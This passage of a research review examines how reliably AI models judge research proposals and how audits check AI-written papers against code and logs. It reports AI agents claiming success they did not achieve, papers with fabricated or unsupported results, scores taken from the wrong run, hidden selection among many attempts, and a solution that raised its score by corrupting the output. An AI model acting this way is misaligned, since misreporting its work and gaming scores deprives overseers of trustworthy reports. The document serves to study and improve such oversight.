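### What a score of 60% means

The best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

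1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.10,

so the model's underlying accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is wider, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. Picking the best of many models also flatters it. If 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would typically have been about 60% too.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. When it scored proposals one at a time, its score also rose with more reasoning, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings. But both settings used the same pairs, so a lucky match with these labels could have raised both scores.

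Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

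Newer models have not done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score somewhat below 50% can be noise with so few pairs, or it can mean that the model consistently applies a standard the researchers don't share, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the 18 pairs.

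One can object that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per comparison and had no web search, so they couldn't look up earlier work. A funder choosing a four-month project would normally want a more thorough review.

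The 77% also comes from researchers who talked to each other, while each model worked alone. Without discussion, people barely agreed. Discussion might raise the models' scores, although in debate experiments by Carro and colleagues it helped a panel of different models and hurt a panel of identical ones.

### Stricter instructions and the soundness of a plan

Experts may agree more easily on whether a project's planned experiments can test its hypothesis, a narrower question than whether the project is worth doing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment using papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results. Ho and colleagues labeled these proposals sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. They kept only papers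 on which the reviewers roughly agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

With a neutral prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. With a strict prompt to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

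| Model | Neutral: unsound approved | Neutral: sound approved | Strict: unsound approved | Strict: sound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 95% | 6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74% | 92% | 20% | 36% |

We can explain why strictness helps so little by treating the judge as if it scores each proposal and approves those above a threshold. Sound proposals score a little higher on average than unsound ones, but the scores overlap a lot. A strict prompt raises the threshold, so the judge rejects more proposals of both kinds. To separate them better, the judge would have to detect something about the proposals that it had missed. On average, the approval rate for sound proposals was 18 percentage points higher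 than for unsound ones with the neutral prompt, and 16 points higher with the strict one.

The strict prompt balanced Claude Opus 4.6's errors much better by moving its approval threshold, but the model became no better at telling the groups apart. If the scores behind its decisions follow bell curves of equal width, its approval rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 with the neutral prompt and 0.76 with the strict one. GPT-5.4 was already fairly strict, and the same instruction made it reject all 1,099 proposals.

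The average judge filters proposals poorly with either prompt. If 60% of the proposals it receives are unsound, 55% of those it passes with the neutral prompt are still unsound. The strict prompt lowers this to 45% but rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. Correcting the pass rate statistically wouldn't help much, because the judge approves sound and unsound proposals at such similar rates.

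Some of the errors might come from the labels, since the conference reviewers had read the whole paper. Strong results may have led a reviewer to give a high soundness score that the plan itself doesn't justify. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results, one researcher per plan. The models with the neutral prompt still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound.

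The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the conference labels on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%, which is a kappa of 0.53. The researchers approved 58% of the plans labeled "sound" and 8% of those labeled "unsound", a difference of 50 points. On the same plans, the difference was at most 38 points for any model with either prompt. The researchers saw only the plans but still recovered much of what the reviewers had concluded from the full papers, so missing information and bad labels can't fully explain the models' poor results.

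Models can detect gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. As with planted errors, models are worse at detecting flaws that don't contradict anything else in the text, such as a weak baseline. An agent that searched for related papers still approved 66% of the unsound proposals it assessed, even at its strictest setting.

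These rates may be out of date because all 12 models predate the current frontier. The newest are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models find many more planted errors than older ones did, but the rerun of TASTE is a reason not to assume that their judgement of proposals has improved as quickly.

### Whether an idea is new

An idea isn't new if an earlier paper contains it, but most ideas overlap with earlier work to some extent, and experts have to decide how much overlap is too much.

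*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities, introduced a test that leaves out disputed cases. It counted an ICLR paper's idea as novel if most of the paper's reviewers praised the idea's originality, none disputed it, and the paper was in the top tenth of its area. The less novel ideas came from papers in the bottom tenth, whose reviewers said the opposite. A second version of the test replaced the less novel ideas with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt.

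No reviewer had rated the generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that they were less novel than the best human ones. To check this, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing which idea was human. The professor judged the human idea more novel in all 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

When models judged one idea at a time, Opus 4.6 did fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 0.81 on the human ideas and 0.89 when the less novel ideas were generated. The other five models scored between 0.61 and 0.78. All six were sensitive to small changes in their instructions, but in different ways. One prompt for comparing two ideas included a sentence saying that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of them novel and the other not. Without that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 53 points, and its verdict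 changed on 56% of the pairs.

Some of those changes may have been to a tie, which Sternlicht and colleagues counted as a failure. But two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this kind of test shows poor judgement without relying on any expert's opinion.

On pairs of human ideas, leaving out the same sentence lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. A laboratory that tested both judges on published papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though it was less steady than Opus 4.6 when judging AI-generated ideas.

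Showing the judge five abstracts of related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and for several models it made no clear difference. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web without limit, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, at ten times the cost.

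Developers often use such judges to show that one system's ideas are more novel than another's. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. A developer could easily get an apparent improvement of that size by choosing the prompt.

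Model judges may also favor ideas written by models. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind recent papers and had models write alternatives from the same background. Model judges rated the alternatives highly novel and preferred them even more strongly in direct comparisons, while experts in the field preferred the original questions.

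An abstract's wording could also influence a model's judgment. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 articles from a national assessment of British research. ChatGPT gave higher average scores, especially for originality, to abstracts that contained phrases claiming novelty. This may be because more original papers use such phrases more often. But these articles also tended to rank higher with ChatGPT than their departments' average scores from human assessors would suggest, so the phrases themselves may have had some effect.

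### Using later results as the reference

Because expert opinion is an uncertain reference, several researchers have instead tried to judge ideas by what happens after they appear. Citations are the easiest evidence to collect. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, asked models to predict from summaries which papers would gather citations faster. Leading models did badly, but the researchers suspect the measure is flawed. Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, points out that citations favour work that is already well cited and reflect a paper's use more than its novelty.

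Proposals can also be judged against what researchers later publish. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with 2026 work in the same fields. The models matched the broad directions of that work but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, a good idea that nobody pursued would lower a model's score, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts what will be fashionable.

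Models look much better when experiments determine which ideas work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But agents that can measure the effect of each idea can try many and keep what works, without having to recognise a good one in advance.

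*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly. A model planned experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate agent did all the coding. Sherburn measured skill by how little computing a researcher's experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

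In Sherburn's test, the problem was fixed and the model saw the result of each experiment before planning the next, so it could recover from a poor choice. In TASTE, the model must judge which project is worth starting, without any feedback. Sherburn's result therefore doesn't show that models have excellent judgement or that TASTE's labels are bad.

Low agreement with experts can come from both poor judgement by the model and unreliable expert labels, and the balance differs between questions. For soundness, the model's judgement seems to be the larger problem, since researchers with the same limited information did clearly better. For novelty, models changed their verdicts after small edits to the prompt, which is a fault in the models however reliable the labels are. The balance is less clear for judgements of a project's worth. A score near chance on TASTE shows that a model can't yet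 stand in for these ten researchers, but it doesn't show that the model's choices would lead to worse research.

Experimental results could settle part of that question. According to *The Novelty Problem*, a blog post about two studies by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated models' research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas (5.64 versus 4.84 on a ten-point scale). Then 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours turning ideas from both groups into papers. When reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the papers, the scores for the models' ideas fell. How experts rate a proposal can therefore be a poor guide to how they will rate the finished work.

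Results are more useful for checking predictions, such as whether a technique will generalise, than for checking soundness. In the wetland study the score did improve, so a judge that approved the claim would have looked right until someone checked the null controls. A well-designed experiment can be worth running even if it finds no effect. The outcome also depends on how well someone carries out the plan. For research on the risks of future AI systems, the relevant outcome may not exist for years.

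If a laboratory runs only the proposals that its judge approves, it will never learn which good ones the judge rejected. To measure how often the judge approves bad proposals and rejects good ones, the laboratory would also have to run a random sample of the rejected proposals, and have reviewers who don't know the judge's verdicts assess all the results. AI agents make this cheaper in fields where experiments run on a computer, provided that people can trust the agents' reports of what they found.

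## Audits of research carried out by AI systems

AI agents often report that they have finished a task when they haven't. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 test of 97 scientific workflows in which the best agents completed only 20. In the same test, three quarters of the failed runs by one agent program, Claude Code, ended with a message saying that the work was complete.

A laboratory that acts on such messages, or on the same agents' papers, needs a way to compare them with what the agents did, and audits provide one. The auditor, a person or another model, either reads a paper more closely than the automated reviewer that passed it or examines its artefacts (the code, data, logs and intermediate results behind it).

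### From idea to paper

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes a project from idea to paper. The system starts from a few papers on a topic, follows their citations through a scholarly database and reads up to 100 related papers in full. A model then proposes approaches and scores each one for novelty and feasibility. Agents write code for the most promising approaches in parallel branches, and an evaluation program scores the code. The system keeps the best branches, starts new ones from them and repeats the cycle. It then runs ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Finally, a model writes the paper.

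Models judge the system's work at several of these points. One scores the ideas before any experiments are run. Another criticises an outline of the paper, looking for exaggerated claims and missing comparisons. After the full draft is written, a claim verifier compares each statement with the evidence recorded for it, and a model rewrites or deletes the statements that fail. Ordinary programs do some of the simpler checks, such as whether the score in the outline matches that of the best run. Other systems, including The AI Scientist, also have a model review the finished paper.

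Each stage works from the output of the one before, so an early mistake can spread. If a summary of the experiments contains the wrong score, the abstract, the results and the conclusion will probably all repeat it. Meng and colleagues point out that such a paper looks coherent because the same error appears throughout. Models are good at noticing when two passages contradict each other, but an error repeated consistently creates no contradiction for them to notice.

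### What agents say about their own runs

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with an audit of the logs. The researchers asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and fixed the target result and the tolerance in advance. Each agent ended its run with a report on what it had measured and whether it had succeeded.

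Claude Sonnet 5 then audited every run, with instructions to treat the agent's report as unverified. It traced each reported number to the execution that produced it. When the logs were inconclusive, it wrote scripts to recompute the result from the saved outputs. A run scored zero if its number came from the paper or from a constant the agent had typed into the code.

In 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 successes and the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor found only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor found 27. At least 8 of the 73 successes were therefore never claimed, which means that at least 63 of the 128 claims, about half, failed the audit. Discounting every agent's claims by the same fraction wouldn't correct for this, because MiniMax-M2.7 greatly overstated its success and DeepSeek-V4-Flash understated it.

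The auditor makes mistakes too. Three people graded the runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores, and their verdicts matched the auditor's with an F1 of 0.82. If they passed about as many runs as the auditor did, they agreed on about 60 of the 73 runs it passed. The human graders may have been wrong about some of the other 13. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, and the most capable agents may describe their results more accurately than the agents tested.

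### Papers that passed automated review

A paper that has passed review looks much more trustworthy than an agent's closing message. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that trust is justified. Six automated research systems received research briefs based on eight outstanding papers from the ICML 2025 conference. They produced 45 manuscripts, of which 8 were too short to review. Three model reviewers, on a platform built for a conference on AI scientists, assessed the other 37 and accepted 10.

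Each accepted paper then went to three human reviewers with research experience in machine learning. Their average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Gaddipati and colleagues sometimes describe this figure as 59% of the accepted papers, but that is impossible with ten papers, and their results section refers to evaluations. Salunkhe and colleagues also read it as a share of reviews.

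Some of these faults were visible in the papers themselves, so the automated reviewers could have noticed them without the code or logs. The one accepted paper from the system AI-Researcher still had template placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" in its experimental section. The human reviewers unanimously rated it a strong reject.

The human reviewers probably missed other faults as well. CycleResearcher writes papers without running any experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers must be invented. Yet the reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system. Some of those papers may have contained few experimental claims, but the result still suggests that a careful human reader can easily miss invented results when the writing is fluent. Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the underlying experiments.

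The 59% could also be too high. The researchers told the reviewers that AI systems had written the papers, to discourage charitable readings, and this may have made the reviewers quicker to suspect fabrication. A control group of human-written papers presented as AI-written would have helped measure that effect.

Gaddipati and colleagues compared the automated and human scores for the ten papers. The correlation was 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for significance, but only 0.29 for the overall rating. They conclude that automated review may be good enough for coarse filtering, but the evidence for this is thin. With ten papers, the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation may be no lower than the other two. Human reviewers also did not assess the 27 rejected papers, so it is unknown how many good papers the filter removed.

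Salunkhe and colleagues cite a similar gap for Agent Laboratory, another automated research system. Its developers found that model reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. The model's scores could still be useful if they were always 2.3 points too high, because one could subtract 2.3. But this correction fails if the model overrates some papers and underrates others, and the averages don't show whether it does.

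The choice of model reviewer can matter even more. Salunkhe and colleagues cite tests of AI-Researcher in which one model judged 13.64% of the system's papers comparable to the human originals, while another judged 81.82% comparable. Those percentages fit 3 and 18 papers out of 22. A developer who reported only the second model's verdicts could claim that the system nearly matches human researchers.

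Agreement between models doesn't show which of them is right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score 75 AI-written papers. Claude's and Gemini's rankings had a correlation of 0.91, while GPT-5.4's correlation with each of them was only about 0.32. The researchers take the 0.91 correlation as evidence that the scores are reliable, and note that Claude and Gemini also agree closely with a combined score. But this second agreement is unsurprising, because they calculated the combined score from the models' own reviews. Claude and Gemini may also miss the same flaws. If only GPT-5.4 noticed a real flaw, this method would treat its score as the outlier.

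### Failures that the manuscript hides

Some failures can't be found by reading the text, however carefully. Suppose an agent tries ten versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%. It tests them on 200 cases, where chance typically moves a score by about 3 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 75% on average. The agent then writes a paper about that version and leaves out the other nine.

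The agent ran ten versions of the method and chose one after seeing the test scores. The paper correctly reports that the method scored 75% on the test, and its tables and text agree, but the method would score about 70% on new cases. A judge that sees only the manuscript, however capable, has little basis for distinguishing this paper from one about a method that really is 75% accurate, because both could contain the same sentences. A judge that also has the logs can see how the version was chosen and ask for a test on new cases.

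Meng and colleagues found a related failure in papers by The AI Scientist-v2. In a task about placing language models on graphics processors, the code submitted as the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation run. The model writing the paper had received summaries of every stage and picked a favourable number from the wrong one. Seven of the system's papers reported scores that did not reproduce, and in four of them the cause was a number taken from the wrong stage, although one of those four reported a score that was too low. A check that only looked for 25.39 in the logs would have passed the paper, so an auditor has to confirm that the number came from the code the paper describes.

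The example comes from an audit of 75 papers, 15 from each of five automated research systems. The systems all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on the same five problems in computer systems. Meng and colleagues reran each solution and compared the result with the paper's score, leaving out one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed. They also looked up every reference and had a model judge several times whether each paper's code matched its methods section. People confirmed the flagged scores and references, but checked only a sample of the judgements about methods. A separate model reviewer, ScholarPeer, decided which papers to accept.

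| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Methods section matches code | Accepted by ScholarPeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

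A system can do well on one check and badly on another. DeepScientist's scores were nearly all reproducible, but it invented a fifth of its references and usually described a different method from the one in its code. AutoResearchClaw did worst on methods because the model that wrote its papers was given only information about the experiments, not the solution's logic, so it made up algorithms to fit.

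Some failures in the table are not false claims. Several of AutoResearchClaw's solutions crashed when rerun because a file was missing, and some of its scores differed because of random variation. Adapting The AI Scientist-v2 to these problems left extra tuning code in its files, which makes it look worse on methods than it should. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on that check. They also designed ScientistOne to meet the standard they later used to rank it, so its lead is better evidence for the value of building in such checks than for the quality of its research in general.

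The table can't show how well ScholarPeer's verdicts match the audit for individual papers, because Meng and colleagues don't say whether the nine accepted papers passed the other checks. ScholarPeer also gave three ScientistOne papers on the same problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. According to the researchers, the rejected papers exaggerated, for example by calling a result "near-optimal", while the accepted ones made more careful claims from the same data. Exaggeration is a fault, but a developer could raise such a score by toning down the wording without improving the research.

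A judge with access to the code can still miss a problem in it. One task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. AI-Researcher's solution moved values between columns, which raised the score but ruined the table, and a majority of model judges flagged it. A DeepScientist solution used the same trick, but only two of five judge runs flagged it, so the majority vote cleared it. A better judge could fix this failure, unlike the hidden selection of results.

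### Reading logs and running code

Logs seem to help most when a failure leaves an explicit trace. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that, in tests by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, automated verifiers with access to execution logs found nearly all of the execution failures that the researchers had planted, but fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code. This difference is plausible because a crash usually produces an error message, while a judge can find a mismatch between paper and code only by understanding both and comparing them.

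In *FactReview* (2026), Yue, Ouyang and colleagues go further by running the paper's code. They cite *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, for the point that detecting an error can require evidence outside the manuscript. *FactReview* splits a paper into separate claims, then checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. If a claim can be settled only by running the code, an agent runs it. The agent may fix file paths or missing software but not change the experiment, and a result counts only if it uses the same dataset, metric and model as the claim.

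One paper claimed that its program generates 3D city scenes controlled by written instructions. FactReview ran the program twice on the same scene, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene, so the instruction made no difference at that step. A single model call that assessed the paper and available code documentation marked the claim of text control as supported. FactReview and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both marked it as questionable.

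Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers with expert labels for individual claims. It marked 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex and 29.6% for the single call, all using GPT-5.5. FactReview recognised 77.6% of the supported claims, compared with 81.7% for Codex and 76.8% for the single call. If 60% of claims were flawed or questionable, they would make up about 12% of the claims that FactReview marked as supported, compared with 22% for Codex and 37% for the single call. With a more lenient threshold, FactReview recognised more supported claims than Codex and still approved fewer flawed or questionable ones, so its advantage doesn't come only from being stricter.

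Running code contributed little to this result. Only 28 of the papers had code, and running it produced valid evidence for only 8 of them. When FactReview didn't run code, the share of bad claims it approved in the 28 papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, which could easily be noise. Removing the check of experimental design had a larger effect, raising the share across all 300 papers from 6.8% to 12.7%. Letting a model assign the final verdicts, instead of a program that applied fixed rules to the same evidence, raised it to 12.4%.

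FactReview's test probably understates what running the code could add inside a laboratory, so it doesn't show that artefacts matter less than careful reading. Of the 28 papers, 11 lacked data or other resources, 9 had software problems and 7 had code that crashed. A laboratory that audits its own agents can avoid most of these obstacles, because it already has the data, the models and a computer on which the code has run. It also has the logs of abandoned experiments, which authors rarely publish.

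The logs have to be complete, and the agent shouldn't be able to choose what goes into them. ScientistOne attaches a log line to each number in its papers, and 627 of 639 numbers matched their line to within 5%. This protects well against invented numbers, but it would not expose an agent that ran ten versions and recorded only one. It is safest for the program that runs the experiments to save every run automatically where the agent can't edit it.

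Audit reports can also save people time. Yue and colleagues had ten graduate students review 36 papers. Without a report, the students found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes. With a FactReview report they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, and with a Codex report 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours FactReview, because the annotators who compiled the list of known problems started from claims FactReview had extracted. Like the authors who tried Google's Paper Assistant Tool, the students could check an objection before accepting it.

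### Evidence from conferences

Conferences can test AI review on a scale that few laboratories can match. The AAAI-26 pilot, for example, produced nearly 23,000 AI reviews, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records. Wang, Li and colleagues, who wrote the survey, warn that a helpful review doesn't prove that the evaluation behind it is reliable. To measure reliability, organisers could rerun the code of a random sample of papers and compare the results with the AI and human reviews.

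A challenge based on ICML 2026 papers came closer to such a test. Agents tried to reproduce published results and kept logbooks, which a model then judged. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told this judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work, and that the organisers rechecked every claim that a published result was false. This is a sensible use of limited human time, since a false accusation can harm an author. But it catches only false alarms, not errors the agents missed, so it improves precision and leaves recall unknown.

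Models may also be too ready to accept what other models have written. Newsroom America reported on 5 December 2026 that nine AI systems, acting as adjudicators, had read other AI systems' reviews of a paper rejected by a machine-learning conference and then unanimously recommended accepting it. If all nine relied on the same reviews, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a single verdict.

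A single case can't show how often this happens, and conferences sometimes reject good papers. A better test would give the adjudicators many papers and vary what they read first, for example AI reviews, human reviews or nothing. If their verdicts followed the reviews even when the code contradicted the reviews, an extra layer of AI adjudicators would provide little protection.

Wang and colleagues also cite controlled studies in which changes to a paper raised AI reviewers' scores without improving its evidence.

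### Old systems and small samples

The error rates in these audits go out of date quickly. Most of the systems in MLReplicate ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which their developers have since replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, and they give examples of how fast scores have risen. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computations, the top result was 21% in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%. On a set of real scientific workflows, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%.

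A newer model doesn't always remove the problem, though. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on two open research problems for six days. Experts rejected both of its papers, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Yet ScientistTwo, which uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, wrote papers that human reviewers rated about as highly as accepted conference papers. Its research problems came with programs that could score a solution, so they may have been easier. An audit's result can therefore depend on the surrounding software and the tasks as well as the model.

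Better judges will also find more of the faults visible in a paper, such as leftover placeholders, but they can't recover a discarded experiment that appears in neither the manuscript nor the files. Complete logs should therefore remain useful after all of the percentages are out of date.

The samples are small as well. The methods described in ScientistOne's papers matched the code in 14 of 15 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 68% to nearly 100%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because the 15 papers cover only five problems. MLReplicate's human reviews cover ten papers, half of them from one system.

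Nearly all of this research is in machine learning or computer systems, where an auditor can repeat an experiment by running code. This also works in some other fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. In a chemistry laboratory, an auditor could inspect the instrument's records and repeat the data analysis, but would need new samples and equipment to repeat the experiment.

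These audits also don't show that AI systems are less reliable than human researchers, because they rarely apply the same checks to human papers. Human research often fails such checks too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 *Science* papers and reproduced about a quarter of them. These failures differ in kind from those in the AI papers, since many authors didn't supply what the researchers needed. To find out whether AI-written papers need stricter checks, researchers would have to audit human and AI papers on the same problems, with complete artefacts for both, without telling the auditors who wrote each one.

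## What happens when a judge's verdicts select or train the producer

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of papers or proofs. A laboratory that keeps only the work its judge approves, or trains a model on the judge's scores, ends up with a different mix of work from the one in the test. For example, a judge might catch 99% of the wrong proofs in a test set and miss only those that cite a nonexistent theorem. If the producer starts citing such theorems in all its wrong proofs, the same judge's recall falls from 99% to almost nothing.

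Selection can go badly even before the producer adapts, because most candidates in a search for new results are wrong.

### Choosing results that pass

An AI system might produce 1,000 candidate results, of which 50 are right. A judge that passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones accepts 45 right results and 95 wrong ones. About two thirds of the accepted results are wrong, although the judge's verdicts are correct 90% of the time. Aletheia's screening of Erdős problems produced a similar share of flawed answers.

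Generating more candidates can't lower the probability that a wrong answer passes, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. With 10,000 candidates, the same judge would accept 450 right results and 950 wrong ones.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts at one problem and submits a random one of those that pass. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that pass, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. The share of all attempts that pass is s = tp + f(1 − p), and

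P(submitted answer is right) = (tp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The first factor is the share of passing attempts that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. More attempts raise only the second factor. With the numbers above, the first factor, tp / s, is 32%, so the system's success rate can't exceed 32% however many attempts it makes.

| Attempts | At least one is right | At least one passes | Submitted answer is right |
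|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% | 32% |

A judge that passes fewer wrong results raises the limit. If it passed only 1% of wrong results, it would accept 45 right ones and about 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted results would be right. To get the share of wrong results among those accepted down to 5%, it could pass only about 0.25% of the wrong ones. Passing every right result instead of 90% would hardly help, because the judge would still accept 95 wrong results alongside the 50 right ones. A laboratory searching for rare correct results should therefore prefer a strict judge, even one that rejects a good deal of correct work.

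More attempts can make the accepted answers less accurate when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 50% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5% right. With one attempt at each question, 23% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. If the system keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, 39% are wrong, because most of the additional accepted answers are to hard questions.

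Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect on programming problems. A short set of tests acted as the judge, and a longer, hidden set provided the reference labels. They counted a right solution as a gain of 1 and tried various penalties for a wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. When the penalty for a wrong solution was larger than the gain from a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

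Their results also show a limit to how far a weak model can catch up by trying again until a solution passes. Among solutions that passed the short tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. If 80% of a weak model's passing solutions are right, no number of attempts will let it match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first try.

Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong solutions are more likely to pass. On one set of programming problems, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong solutions passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This doesn't contradict the finding about weaker models, because a strong model writes few wrong solutions, but those few are hard to catch. This is another reason to measure a judge again whenever the producer improves. Raising the threshold for the stronger model can remove the difference when a judge gives numerical scores, but pass/fail tests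 have no threshold to adjust.

Adding judges helps on some tasks but not others, because a majority vote amplifies the majority view. If three quarters of judges would accept an answer, a vote of nine randomly chosen judges accepts it 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight model judges. On competition mathematics, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one verdict with a vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. This raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

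Some systems submit the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random one that passes. The result then depends on how accurate the judge's highest ratings are. In Iyengar's data, choosing by a score that combined many judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy in mathematics, compared with about 81% for choosing among the answers that judges accepted. On the science questions, the combined score gave about 43%, worse than a single judge's verdict (46% to 49%). Testing both methods on a small set of labelled questions from the intended field would have shown this before the laboratory committed to either.

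### When the score becomes the reward

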